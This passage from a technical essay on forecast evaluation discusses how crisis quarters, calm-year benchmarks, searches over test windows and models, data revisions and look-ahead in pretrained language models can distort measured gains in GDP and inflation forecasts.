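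In Siliverstovs's 2019 study, the plot for the monthly-indicator model is mostly flat in expansions and jumps in recessions. A steady rise to the same height would have been stronger evidence of a general improvement.

A shock as large as the pandemic makes the plot hard to read, because one jump sets the vertical scale and flattens everything else. Siliverstovs therefore also plots the MSE ratio, recalculated as each quarter is added. The expansion quarters enter first, then those of 2007–2009, then those of 2020, with the smallest differentials first within each group. For nowcasts made ten weeks before the GDP release, the model's MSE was 28% above that of the historical mean after all the expansion quarters were added, 31% below it after the 2007–2009 recession and 82% below it after the two quarters of 2020.

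### When the benchmark has almost no error

In a calm year, the benchmark may be so accurate that even a small miss by the model is large in percentage terms. Suppose a third year follows the original eight quarters, and the benchmark misses by 0.01 and the model by 0.04 in each quarter. The model's RMSE for that year is four times the benchmark's. With all twelve squared errors pooled, the RMSE reduction falls only from 12.6% to 12.0%, because the calm year accounts for less than 0.1% of the benchmark's squared error. But averaging the three yearly RMSE ratios gives 1.92, which makes the model look 92% worse than the benchmark.

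Pooled errors are sensitive to crises, while averages of yearly ratios are sensitive to calm years. If the benchmark made no error in a year, that year's ratio would be undefined.

Calm years changed the result of *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*, a 2025 European Central Bank (ECB) study by de Bondt and Sun. They gave ChatGPT the press releases for the euro area's Purchasing Managers' Index, a monthly survey of about 5,000 companies, and asked it to rate economic activity from −4 to +4 based on each release's roughly two pages of commentary. They averaged the monthly ratings, multiplied the average by an estimated coefficient and added the result to an existing nowcast of quarterly GDP growth. With a coefficient of 0.05, for example, an average rating of +2 raises the nowcast by 0.1 percentage points.

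They used two benchmarks: the ECB and Eurosystem staff projections, and the first official GDP estimate from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. They measured errors against the latest GDP figure available when they wrote. The test ran from 2016 to the second quarter of 2024, and they re-estimated the coefficient once a year, using either an expanding sample or the latest eight years.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's error, 2016–2019 | Benchmark's error, 2023–2024 | Average gain from ChatGPT ratings, 2016–2022 |
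|---|---|---|---|
| Staff projections | 0.079 | 0.018 | 8–9% |
| First GDP estimate | 0.048 | 0.006 | 17–18% |

The abstract puts the average gain at about 20%, excluding the two most recent years. That figure is generous for the gain over the first GDP estimate and more than double the gain over the staff projections. The statistical evidence for these gains is also modest. On the Clark-West test, the improvement over the staff projections was significant at the 10% level for 2016–2019, and the improvement over the first GDP estimate for 2016–2022, but only with the eight-year sample.

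In *GDP nowcasting power of PMI news releases using ChatGPT* (2025), de Bondt and Sun report results that varied greatly from year to year. The ratings substantially improved the forecasts in 2017 but made them worse in 2023 and 2024, when the largest ratios of the model's error to the benchmark's were between 2.5 and 3.9. Each full year has only four forecasts, and 2024 has two, so large swings are unsurprising. De Bondt and Sun advise caution because of this variation.

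The losses of 2023 and 2024 were small in absolute terms. The model's error in those years was between 0.003 and 0.042, so even the worst version was more accurate than the first GDP estimate had been in 2016–2019. The percentages were poor because the benchmarks' errors had fallen almost to zero.

De Bondt and Sun call these errors RMSEs, but they look more like MSEs. RMSEs would be in percentage points of quarterly growth, and in the paper's regressions for 2008–2024, the first GDP estimate has a typical error of about 0.25 points even without the extreme quarters, five times the 0.048 in the table. If the published figures are MSEs, the first estimate's RMSE was about 0.22 points in 2016–2019 and 0.08 in 2023–2024, and the model's was at most 0.20 in the later period. If the percentage gains were calculated from the same figures, the reported 17–18% would be a reduction in MSE, equivalent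 to about 9% in RMSE.

The benchmark's record is near-perfect because the GDP figures it was tested against were not yet final. Statistical offices revise GDP as more complete data arrive, particularly on services, and de Bondt and Sun note that final figures can take up to three years. For the second quarter of 2024, the latest figure was still the first estimate, so the test compared the benchmark with itself. Its error was therefore zero, and any model that changed the first estimate was bound to do worse. The results for 2023 and 2024 could improve or worsen when the revisions are complete, and until then they are weak evidence against the ratings. The 2016–2022 results are less affected because there has been more time to revise the GDP figures for those years.

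The two years should also have had little effect on the overall result. The first estimate's squared errors in those six quarters add up to less than 5% of the total for the 16 quarters of 2016–2019, and the share would be even smaller if the pandemic were included. Yet when the test extends to 2024, de Bondt and Sun report significantly poorer performance in three of their four comparisons. This suggests that their multi-year figures are averages of yearly ratios, in which a calm year counts as much as a turbulent one.

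### Ways of dealing with a crisis

The simplest response is to drop the crisis quarters. In the nine-quarter example, this restores the 12.6% reduction, which is the evidence from ordinary times. Dropping them is appropriate if a user wants to know how the model performs in ordinary times and has another plan for emergencies. But the New York nowcasts would lose nearly all of their measured gain, which came from the quarters when a warning was most useful.

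Dropping quarters is safer when the rule uses only information that the forecaster had at the time. De Bondt and Sun define extreme quarters by very low readings or abrupt changes in the business survey, which is available long before the final GDP figures. Their rule identifies the first quarter of 2009 and the first three of 2020. They left these quarters out when estimating the coefficient with an expanding sample, but still scored the forecasts for 2020. A crisis can distort a model's coefficients, and a researcher can prevent this by leaving the crisis out of the estimation without hiding the forecast errors. A rule that removes the quarters with the largest forecast errors can't be justified in this way, because the test is meant to measure those errors.

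Siliverstovs recommends reporting results for recessions and expansions separately, alongside the result for the whole test period, so that readers can apply their own weights. In the test of the monthly-indicator model, 13% of quarters were in recession. If recessions made up only 5% of quarters and accuracy within each phase stayed the same, the RMSE reduction would be 12% instead of 22%.

Separate figures for recessions and expansions can also mislead, because nobody knows for certain in advance when a recession will come. Suppose growth is 3% in nine quarters out of ten and −3% in the tenth, with no warning. The benchmark always forecasts the mean, 2.4%, and a pessimistic rival always forecasts 1.4%. The rival's RMSE is 19% lower in recessions, although it has no information about when they will come. Its RMSE is 167% higher in expansions and 14% higher overall. A gain in recessions is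 therefore convincing only if the model does not make larger errors than the benchmark in expansions.

The New York model's release-week nowcasts pass this check because they matched the historical mean in expansions and were far better than it in the 2007–2009 recession. The nowcasts made 20 weeks earlier fail because they were 31% worse than the mean in expansions and 12% better in that recession. Early signs of the recession could produce this pattern, but so could generally lower forecasts.

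A third option is a loss function that gives less weight to large errors. With absolute errors, the crisis quarter in the nine-quarter example still accounts for 82% of the benchmark's total error, and the reduction in mean absolute error is 18%, compared with 9.1% when that quarter is excluded. Capping every error at 1 percentage point instead makes the crisis quarter a tie and reduces the RMSE gain to 4.9%, but it also removes any credit for a real warning. Absolute errors can also reward forecasts that ignore a small risk of recession, as the earlier comparison of means and medians showed.

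Siliverstovs's study of the monthly-indicator model also scored density forecasts, which assign probabilities to the whole range of possible outcomes. The log score depends on the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and it usually penalises a large miss less steeply than squared error does. For versions of the models in which volatility changes over time, recessions produced about 54% of the gain in the log score, compared with about 90% of the gain when using squared errors and constant volatility. The gain per quarter in the log score was still almost eight times as large in recessions as in expansions.

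One can argue for keeping the crisis at full weight because bad forecasts do the most damage then. A central bank that misses a recession may set interest rates wrongly for months, whereas an error of a few tenths of a point in a normal year may change nothing. If the harm from an error grows with its square, the reduction in MSE over the whole window measures how much harm the better forecast would have prevented. But the harm may stop growing long before an error reaches 30 points. Someone who planned for normal growth in the second quarter of 2020 would have gained little from the New York model's slightly smaller miss at 20 weeks, even though that smaller miss reversed the ranking.

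Crises are also rare, even when crisis quarters get full weight. The New York nowcasts include only two recessions, which had very different causes, so success in the first would be a poor guide to the size of the gain in the next. For a user who cares mainly about crises, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of crises than to the number of quarters.

### The inflation surge of 2021–2023

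Post-pandemic inflation tested forecasters for longer than the collapse of 2020, because they had to predict both a rise and a fall. *Deep-π\** (Montes-Galdón, 2026) describes an ECB model of US trend inflation, the persistent part of price rises. Its neural network uses 122 economic indicators to predict how the trend moves. To check how the model would have done at the time, Montes-Galdón re-estimated it every month from December 2020 to November 2023.

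During the surge, the neural network's inflation forecasts were more accurate than those of a random walk and of the trend-and-noise model that Stock and Watson prefer as a benchmark, but only about as accurate as an autoregression's. A researcher who left out the autoregression could have presented these results as a clear success for the neural network over simple methods.

In early 2021, professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.0% over the next year. The version of the model's trend designed to predict the coming year was close to 4%, and inflation turned out to be 7.3%. The forecasters were too low by 5.3 points and the model by about 3.3, so the difference in their squared errors (the loss differential) was about 17 in the model's favour.

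The professional forecasters were better at anticipating the fall. The model's estimates reflected a link seen in 2021, when inflation rose after the labour market became tight, and this link was weaker in 2022. Its trend therefore came down only as monthly inflation fell. If the model missed by 2 points on the way down and the forecasters by 1, each forecast would give a squared-error differential of −3, and about six of them would cancel the model's single success in early 2021. A comparison that ended at the peak would leave out these losses. One that continued through 2023 could still show a lower squared error for the model, even if the forecasters had been closer in most months.

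The 36 monthly estimation dates also provide little independent evidence, because the year-ahead forecasts overlap and all come from one surge and its reversal.

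## Choosing the test window or the model after seeing the results

The inflation surge showed that a test's end date can change which forecast looks better. The start date can matter just as much. In the eight-quarter example, the RMSE reduction is 12.6% over the full window, 5.3% if the test starts in the fourth quarter and 19.1% if it starts in the sixth. A researcher who sees all three figures before choosing a window can report the largest without making an arithmetic error. But the usual p-value will be too low, because it is calculated as if the researcher had fixed the window in advance. Picking the best of several models after seeing their results also makes the p-value too low.

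### How repeated testing produces false gains

Suppose a researcher compares twenty models with a benchmark, and all twenty are exactly as accurate as the benchmark. For each model, a one-sided test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring it over the benchmark. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Real comparisons are not independent, because every model is compared with the same benchmark over the same periods. If the benchmark has an unlucky two years, all twenty models look good. If the errors of every pair of methods, including the benchmark, are equally correlated, half the variance of each measured gain comes from the benchmark's luck, and any two gains have a correlation of 0.5. The chance of at least one false success is then 34%. If the models are close variants of each other and their gains have a correlation of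 0.9, the chance falls to 14%. The expected number of false successes is still one, as it is for independent comparisons, but correlated models tend to succeed or fail together.

The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.25% here. This keeps the chance of any false success at or below 5% however the tests are correlated, but it misses more real gains than necessary when the models are similar.

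### Searching over start dates

Windows that differ only in their start date overlap, so their results are also correlated. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out how far a search over start dates raises the false-positive rate. They compared nested models under expanding estimation and tested whether the larger model's extra coefficients were zero. Their statistic is the sum of the loss differentials divided by the error variance. With one useless extra coefficient and a constant error variance, it follows this distribution in large samples:

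√(1 − s) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + log s,

where s is the share of the data before the first forecast, and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The average is log s, which is negative because estimating a useless coefficient makes forecasts worse.

The derivation also shows that, in large samples, the statistic equals a conventional test statistic for the extra coefficient on all the data, minus the same test statistic on the data before the first forecast, plus log s. Hansen and Timmermann's *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (2015) develops this link. The test on all the data is the same for every start date, so a researcher who tries different start dates is largely searching for an early sample in which the predictor looked useless.

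Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, studied what happens when researchers try different lengths for the estimation sample. With a fixed amount of data, a longer estimation sample leaves a shorter test period. They simulated 200 observations and tried every estimation length from 30 to 170, and then only five lengths.

The last column of the table converts each false-positive rate into the number of independent tests that would produce it.

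| Search, with each test at the 5% level | Chance of a false success | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty models, gains correlated at 0.5 | 34% | 8 |
| Twenty models, gains correlated at 0.9 | 14% | 3 |
| All start dates from 10% to 90% of the data, one extra predictor | 15% | 3 |
| The same start dates, five extra predictors | 22% | 5 |
| 141 estimation lengths | 17.5–25.3% | 4–6 |
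| Five estimation lengths | 12.9–14.5% | 3 |

Trying a few test windows causes much of the increase in false gains that comes from trying them all. Hansen and Timmermann also found that false gains were most likely to appear with a late start date, which leaves a short test. Even searching only start dates between 80% and 90% of the way through the data produced a false gain more than 10% of the time. When a real effect was strong, the smallest p-value was more likely to come from an early start date.

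To correct for a search over start dates, Hansen and Timmermann calculate a p-value for every start date and use the smallest as the test statistic. With one extra predictor, this smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level. For three or more predictors they give a threshold below 0.1%, which is hard to reconcile with their simulations. With five predictors, searching over start dates with a 1% test found a false gain 5.5% of the time, so the threshold should be just under 1%.

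Rossi and Inoue use either the largest or the average test statistic over all estimation lengths. In large samples, running totals of the loss differentials behave like a random walk, so Rossi and Inoue could simulate how the statistics for different lengths move together. For a two-sided comparison of non-nested models, with estimation lengths from 15% to 85% of the data, the 5% critical value for the largest statistic is 2.75 instead of 1.96.

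Hansen and Timmermann applied their test to monthly US share returns for 1926–2010, varying the start of the test period between 1934 and 2002. One model used the default spread, the gap between the yields on lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds. It appeared to beat a constant forecast only when the test period began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Its smallest p-value was 0.034, which rose above 0.10 after adjusting for the search over start dates. A model based on the dividend yield had a smallest p-value below 0.001 and remained significant after the adjustment. For US inflation, adding four factors from 131 economic series to an autoregression gave a smallest p-value of about 0.02, which was not significant after the adjustment.

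Searching over estimation windows can also find predictive ability that a single arbitrary window misses. Rossi and Inoue tested two economic models of exchange rates against a no-change forecast, for 17 combinations of model and country. With a ten-year estimation window, the results were significant for 4 of the 17. When they used the largest statistic over all window lengths, 13 were significant, even at the higher critical value needed to account for the search. When they used the average statistic instead, 4 were significant.

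The 13 successes are weaker evidence than they look. The models did best with short estimation samples, and a forecaster would have had to know that in advance. The test is also a forecast encompassing test, so a model can pass it with a higher RMSE than the benchmark, as with Clark-West. A success also doesn't mean that the model still works. In one of Rossi and Inoue's simulations, a predictor helped only for the first 80 of 200 periods, and their test still detected it 94% of the time.

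### Following relative accuracy through time

If the better model changes over time, the researcher may want to know when it changes instead of averaging over the whole test. The fluctuation test, from Giacomini and Rossi's *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* (2010), tests the null hypothesis that two forecasts are equally accurate at every date. The researcher chooses a window length, averages the loss differential over each window of that length, and divides each average by a standard error based on the variation over the whole test. On the running-total plot described earlier, each average is the slope of the line over one window.

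Plotting the statistic against time shows when either model had a significant lead. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the critical value is about 3.0 if each window covers 30% of the test period, compared with 1.96 for a single window chosen in advance. The higher value accounts for checking many overlapping windows. Giacomini and Rossi also propose a test for a one-time reversal, in which one model permanently takes the lead from the other.

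Suppose a model is ahead by 0.7 standard deviations of the loss differential in the first 40 quarters of an 80-quarter test and behind by the same amount in the last 40. The Diebold-Mariano statistic for the whole test would be about zero. The fluctuation statistic for a 24-quarter window within either half would average 0.7 × √24, or 3.4, in absolute value if the standard error reflected only the variation within each half. But the reversal raises the standard deviation over the whole test by 22%, which lowers the statistic to 2.8, below the critical value. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, instead suggest applying standard tests for structural breaks to the mean of the loss differential.

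The fluctuation test is unreliable with very short windows, so it can't isolate a crisis of two or three quarters and is better suited to slower changes. In a later review of forecasting in unstable conditions, Rossi recommends local measures of accuracy rather than averages. She adds that a model's coefficients and its relative accuracy can each change without the other changing. Testing the coefficients for stability therefore can't replace checking the forecasts.

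### Searching over models

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test for the winner of a search over many models. The null hypothesis is that even the best of them is no more accurate than the benchmark. With squared errors, the procedure is:

1. Calculate each model's average loss differential, and multiply the largest by the square root of the number of forecasts.
2. Build an artificial test window by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random from the real one, using the same dates for every model.
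3. Subtract each model's original average from its new one, so that every model counts as exactly as good as the benchmark. Record the largest result, scaled as in step 1.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of these maxima that exceed the original one.

Using the same dates for every model preserves the correlations between them, and using blocks preserves serial correlation.

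White applied the reality check to daily returns on the S&P 500 over 758 trading days from June 1991 to May 1994. He compared a constant forecast with 3,654 regressions, one for every combination of three out of 29 technical indicators, such as recent price trends. The best regression had an RMSE 0.6% lower than the constant's. Treating it as the only model tried ignores the effect of the search and gives a p-value that is too low, 0.11 compared with 0.37 from the reality check. The search was equivalent to only about four independent tests, on the same conversion as in the table, because the regressions shared both indicators and a benchmark. Counting models can therefore greatly overstate the effect of a search.

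The reality check works only if it includes every model that influenced the choice, including the failures. If an idea came from an earlier paper on the same data, the models tried in that paper must be included too. White's method lets researchers continue each other's searches without sharing their models. They need the data, the benchmark, the list of resampled dates, and the largest value so far in the real test and in each resample.

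Adding very poor models to the reality check makes it harder for a good one to pass, because step 3 treats them all as equal to the benchmark. Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) keeps the null hypothesis but changes the procedure. It divides each average differential by its standard error, so that the noisiest models don't dominate the maximum. It also leaves clearly inferior models at their poor average when resampling. A model is clearly inferior if it is at least √(2 log log T) standard errors below the benchmark, or about 1.7 for 80 forecasts. Suppose one model is 2.5 standard errors ahead of the benchmark, 19 others are far behind, and the comparisons are independent and equally noisy. The p-value is 12% if all twenty models count and 0.6% if only the good one does.

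The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, needs no benchmark. The researcher starts with all the models and tests the null hypothesis that they are equally accurate. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the researcher removes the model with the worst relative performance and tests the rest again, stopping when the test no longer rejects. At the 5% level, the remaining set contains the best model with at least 95% probability in large samples. With a short test period, the procedure may remove few models or none. As with a single Diebold-Mariano test, this would reflect a lack of evidence and would not show that the remaining models are equally accurate.

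### Why selected gains are too large

These procedures correct the p-value but not the measured gain. If twenty models are again exactly as accurate as the benchmark, with an error correlation of 0.9 between every pair of methods, the best of them will on average show an RMSE reduction of about 6% over 80 quarters and about 18% over eight.

Reporting only significant results also exaggerates real gains, especially in short tests. Suppose the true RMSE reduction is 10%, the error correlation is 0.9 and the test is one-sided at the 5% level. With 240 forecasts, nearly every test is significant, and the significant reductions average about 10%. That average rises to 12% with 80 forecasts and 19% with 24.

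A reader can correct for this by considering how large real gains in the field tend to be. Suppose the logs of the true RMSE ratios vary normally around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that most models are within about 10% of the benchmark. The best estimate of a model's log ratio is then the measured one multiplied by

0.05² ÷ (0.05² + standard error²).

With an error correlation of 0.9, a 20% reduction in RMSE shrinks to an estimate of about 11% if it was measured over 80 quarters and 2% if it was measured over eight. Doubling the assumed standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the eight-quarter estimate to only about 6%.

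### Equity premium predictors on later data

Research on the equity premium, the return on shares minus the return on safe assets, shows how published gains can change as later data are added. Economists have proposed many predictors of the premium, from dividend yields to interest rates, and most of these economists have used much the same US data.

Welch and Goyal re-examined these predictors in 2008 and found that most had forecast poorly over the previous 30 years. Hansen and Timmermann note that the historical average generally had a lower MSE than regressions on a single predictor. Campbell and Thompson's restricted regressions, described earlier, did only slightly better than the historical average. Predictability had been unusually strong after the oil shock of the early 1970s, so including those years in a test could make a predictor look more reliable than it was later.

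Goyal, Welch and Zafirov examined 29 variables from 26 papers published after the 2008 study, using data to the end of 2020. More than a third were no longer significant even when fitted to the whole sample. Of the rest, half performed poorly out of sample, and only a small number did reasonably well both in and out of sample. The check was lenient because the data still included the periods in which the original researchers had found the predictors. Selection probably explains part of the decline, but a real pattern can also fade because the economy changes or because investors trade on it.

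### Reused test sets in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often share data sets with a fixed split between training and test periods, which stops each researcher from choosing a convenient start date. But if they design new models after seeing which earlier ones scored well on the same test period, the field as a whole is still selecting models by their results on that period.

In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) criticise the heavy use of nine data sets that became standard for long-range forecasting around 2021. They argue that leading conferences have accepted new models largely because of tiny reductions in MSE on these data. Yet the linear models from Zeng and co-authors had already beaten the leading transformers on all nine in 2022. One of the data sets, on influenza-like illness, has only 966 weekly observations. If the last fifth is the test period,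 it covers only four winters.

Reusing one test set can produce small apparent gains even when the models are no better. Suppose researchers try fifty models, all as accurate as the benchmark, on a test set equivalent to 100 independent forecasts. If every pair of methods, including the benchmark, has an error correlation of 0.98, the best-scoring model will appear to reduce RMSE by about 3%. Saqur and colleagues, however, attribute illusory gains mainly to missing simple benchmarks and to strong daily and seasonal cycles in the data, which simple models can capture just as well. Selection among training runs may also contribute, and could explain why Hewamalage and colleagues could not reproduce FiLM's published error.

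## When test data are truly unseen

Test data may not be truly unseen even if the researcher fixes the model and the test window in advance. Official figures for past years include later corrections, and a language model's training text may describe the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Both are forms of look-ahead, the use of information that was not available on the forecast date.

### Three kinds of test

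In a simulated test on revised data, the researcher takes today's version of each series and withholds the data after each forecast date. This keeps the test outcomes out of the estimated coefficients, but today's version contains corrections that nobody had at the time. For example, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated GDP growth in the first quarter of 2022 at −1.4%, then revised it to −1.5% a month later and −1.6% the month after.

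A simulated test on real-time data uses archived vintages, each of which is a series as it stood on a particular day. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps a large archive of vintages called ALFRED. In a live test, the forecaster records each forecast before the outcome is published.

| Test | What it rules out | What can still flatter the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, revised data | Coefficients fitted to the test outcomes | Later revisions, choices made with hindsight, pretraining on the test period |
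| Simulated, real-time data | The same, and later revisions | Choices made with hindsight, pretraining on the test period |
| Live | All knowledge of the outcome | Publishing only the successes, luck in a short record |

### Machine learning and the Phillips curve on real-time data

Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, forecast US inflation on both revised and real-time data to see how much of machine learning's advantage over the Phillips curve came from hindsight. Their predictors included unemployment, payrolls, GDP, a bond-yield spread and two inflation measures, the consumer price index and the Federal Reserve's preferred PCE index. They re-estimated eight models at every forecast date from February 2007, which gave 208 forecasts three months ahead, 206 six months ahead and 204 twelve months ahead.

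The table shows RMSE reductions relative to the Phillips curve, calculated from the published errors. Gradient boosting adds many small decision trees in sequence, support vector regression fits a flexible curve, and the elastic net is a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients.

| Model | 6 months, revised | 6 months, real-time | 12 months, revised | 12 months, real-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
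| No change | 8% | 8% | −11% | −11% |
| Gradient boosting | 33% | 35% | 25% | 33% |
| Random forest | 7% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Support vector regression | 4% | −2% | 14% | 13% |
| Elastic net | 1% | −6% | 9% | −3% |
| Linear regression, all predictors | −2% | −24% | 8% | −12% |

At three months, no machine-learning model beat the Phillips curve on either kind of data. On real-time data, only one of the twelve Diebold-Mariano tests comparing machine learning with the Phillips curve was significant at the 10% level, the one for gradient boosting at six months (p = 0.097). Twelve tests at that level would produce about one significant result by chance on average. The 33% RMSE reduction at twelve months had a p-value of 0.22.

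Agyekum and Obese also tested whether each model's errors differed between revised and real-time data. Only one of the 24 differences was significant, and they attribute it to a numerical failure. They conclude that revised data give a broadly fair picture of the models' relative accuracy. That holds for gradient boosting, but at twelve months the elastic net and the linear regression go from gains of 8–9% on revised data to losses on real-time data. The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that revised data are a fair guide, because 204 overlapping twelve-month forecasts contain about as much information as 25 independent ones.

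The losses may be exaggerated, because the real-time data look worse than the data a forecaster would have had. Agyekum and Obese report revisions to annual GDP growth of up to 15.1 percentage points between the first release and the latest figure, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite average revisions of just over one point for quarterly growth at an annual rate, and revisions to annual growth should be smaller.

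A likely explanation is a change of base year. Moving the base to a later year raises the level of real GDP and lowers price indices, so dividing a figure on the new base by one on the old base would make GDP growth too high and PCE inflation too low. The average revisions, −1.8 points for GDP growth and +1.4 for PCE inflation, match this pattern in sign. If the same growth rates went into the models, they would have put the models that relied on them at a disadvantage. They could also explain why a random forest relied mainly on PCE inflation in the revised data but made almost no use of it in the real-time data, a difference that Agyekum and Obese attribute to hindsight.

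### Which figure counts as the outcome

Agyekum and Obese scored all their forecasts, including those made from real-time data, against the latest inflation figures. This matters little for consumer prices, where the revisions to annual inflation have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. For GDP, scoring against the first release instead of the latest revision can change the percentage RMSE reduction considerably.

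Suppose that, measured against the first release, the benchmark's RMSE is 0.5 and the model's is 0.4, a reduction of 20%. What happens when the researcher switches to the latest figure depends on the nature of the revisions:

- If revisions add information that nobody could have predicted, with a standard deviation of 0.3, they add 0.09 to both MSEs. The RMSEs become 0.58 and 0.50, and the reduction falls to 14%.
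- If revisions remove measurement error of the same size from the first release, and neither forecast could have predicted that error, they subtract 0.09 from both MSEs. The RMSEs become 0.40 and 0.26, and the reduction rises to 34%.

The difference between the MSEs is 0.09 in every case, and only the denominator changes. A bond trader who reacts to the announcement cares about the first release, while a central bank gauging the state of the economy cares more about the final figure. A researcher should choose between the two figures before seeing the results, because reporting whichever gives the better result is another way of searching for a gain.

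### Look-ahead in pretrained models

Even with real-time data, the test data may not be unseen if the model was built after the forecast date. An autoregression re-estimated at each forecast date uses only data available at the time, but a language model may have trained on text written years later. Time-series foundation models, which are networks trained on huge collections of series and applied to new ones without re-estimation, have the same problem. Carriero and colleagues point out that such a model may have trained on the outcomes it later forecasts, and on revised figures instead of the original ones.

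A small amount of look-ahead can produce a respectable reduction in RMSE. If it moves every forecast 5% of the way towards the true outcome, every error shrinks by 5%, and so does the RMSE. Some errors would still be large, so finding large errors doesn't show that a model was free of look-ahead.

Only outcomes after the training cutoff are certainly unseen, but cutoffs are uncertain. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, prefer to count from the model's release date because stated cutoffs can be misleading. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training data of the open model OLMo-2 for statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The latest document they found dated from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

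A researcher who tests only on unseen outcomes has to use a very short test window. A language model released six months ago has at most two unseen quarters of GDP. By the time it has eight, newer models will have replaced it. Even eight quarters are enough to establish only very large gains, as earlier sections showed.

### Measuring what a model remembers

The simplest check is to give a language model a date and ask what happened. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) does this for individual companies, letting Llama 3.3 answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The probability it gave to "up" or "down" fell sharply for dates after its December 2023 cutoff. It never exceeded 0.001% in 6,619 questions about later company results.

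Arunkumar and colleagues asked language models whether US GDP growth had been above 2% in each of 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. They scored each model by how often it ranked a randomly chosen strong quarter above a weak one. Random guessing would score 50%, but models whose training ended before most of the outcomes scored up to 64%, apparently because their answers varied with the era in a way that happened to match growth. Seven newer models scored 66–83%, and six of them did significantly better than a series of models trained up to different dates, where each question went to one trained only on earlier text.

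The researchers then tested whether this memory improved real-time GDP nowcasts. They had each model rate the Federal Reserve's statements and minutes on matters such as growth and inflation risks, and added the ratings to a statistical nowcast. The test covered 150 forecast dates over 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024, excluding the second and third quarters of 2020. Nowcasts that used ratings from models with later cutoffs had an RMSE between 3.4% lower and 0.9% higher than those that used the dated models' ratings. The test could reliably detect only differences of 9–13% or more.

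The direction of the difference also depended on which year was excluded. Without 2021, all the models with later cutoffs did worse than the dated ones, and without 2020 all did at least as well. A comparison of forecast accuracy can therefore miss memory that is obvious under direct questioning, so finding no difference in accuracy doesn't rule out look-ahead.

Stock returns provide many more observations. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares predictions from models trained up to different years and isolates the part of the signal that comes from training on the test period. A one-standard-deviation increase in that part predicted an extra return of 0.26 percentage points, with a t-statistic above 10. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares two OpenAI models with different training cutoffs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. If the results come from memory, GPT-4o's lead should widen after GPT-3.5's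 cutoff, when only GPT-4o could have trained on the outcomes.

Eliseev and Seleznev developed a test that needs no outcomes. They gave three language models a few economic statistics from a past date, told them to ignore anything after a date three years earlier, and asked for forecasts one year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same statistics but gave the date as February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should make the same forecasts both times. For each of 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, they collected 100 forecasts with the true date and 100 with the false one.

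None of the three models passed. Eliseev and Seleznev caution that a model may react to a date for reasons other than look-ahead, such as seasonal patterns. When they moved the cutoff close to the models' release dates, leaving little later information to ignore, changing the forecast date usually made less difference. That makes look-ahead the more likely explanation, though the test doesn't show how much it would lower the RMSE.

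### Three tests from central banking

The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* tests one-year-ahead forecasts of Czech inflation by two language models, OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2. Economists told the models to assume that a given past quarter was the present and that they had no later information. Those quarters run from the start of 2019 to the third quarter of 2023, and the forecasts are for inflation from 2020 to the third quarter of 2024. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points.

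| Forecast | All 19 quarters | Stable inflation (5) | High inflation (8) | Return to target (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's core model | 5.48 | 0.79 | 8.41 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.28 | 1.09 | 7.94 | 1.81 |
| Financial analysts | 6.63 | 0.96 | 9.99 | 2.31 |
| Grok 2 | 6.19 | 0.50 | 9.05 | 3.45 |

OpenAI o1's RMSE was 20% below the analysts' and 4% below the core model's. But the eight high-inflation quarters account for 99% of the core model's squared error. Over the other eleven quarters, o1's RMSE was 1.53 and the core model's was 0.65.

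Both language models came out in the second half of 2024, when most of these outcomes were already public. o1 was clearly not reproducing memorised figures, since its errors were around 8 points during the surge. However, if its forecasts had started out as accurate as the analysts', moving them only a fifth of the way towards the outcomes would have produced the whole 20% gain. A vague association between 2022 and high inflation might be enough to cause that shift. The Czech National Bank presents the exercise as a first demonstration and warns that such models are less reliable outside their training data.

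In *LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth*, André, Bessec and Goulby (2025) ran a larger comparison for France. They asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for the growth rate in each quarter from 2010 to 2023, without supplying any data, and compared the answers with nowcasts from the Banque de France's econometric models. In the 48 quarters outside 2020–2021, the language models had an RMSE of about 0.20 points, and the central bank's models were more accurate. Over all 56 quarters, the best language models had an RMSE of about 1 point, roughly 65% lower than the RMSE of about 2.9 for the central bank's two main models.

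The eight pandemic quarters produced more than 99% of the central bank models' squared error over the whole period, and their outcomes are also the ones that appear most often in text written afterwards. The benchmark was also weak in those quarters, because the Banque de France relied on a dashboard of high-frequency data instead of its usual models.

André and colleagues took look-ahead seriously and ran several checks, but none is decisive:

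- The language models' explanations did not mention the pandemic before February 2020. This shows that the wording respected the date, but the numbers could still reflect later information.
- The language models were more accurate against the first release of GDP than against the latest revision. André and colleagues argue that a model drawing on later knowledge would be closer to the latest figure. But newspapers report first releases widely, so a model could have memorised those.
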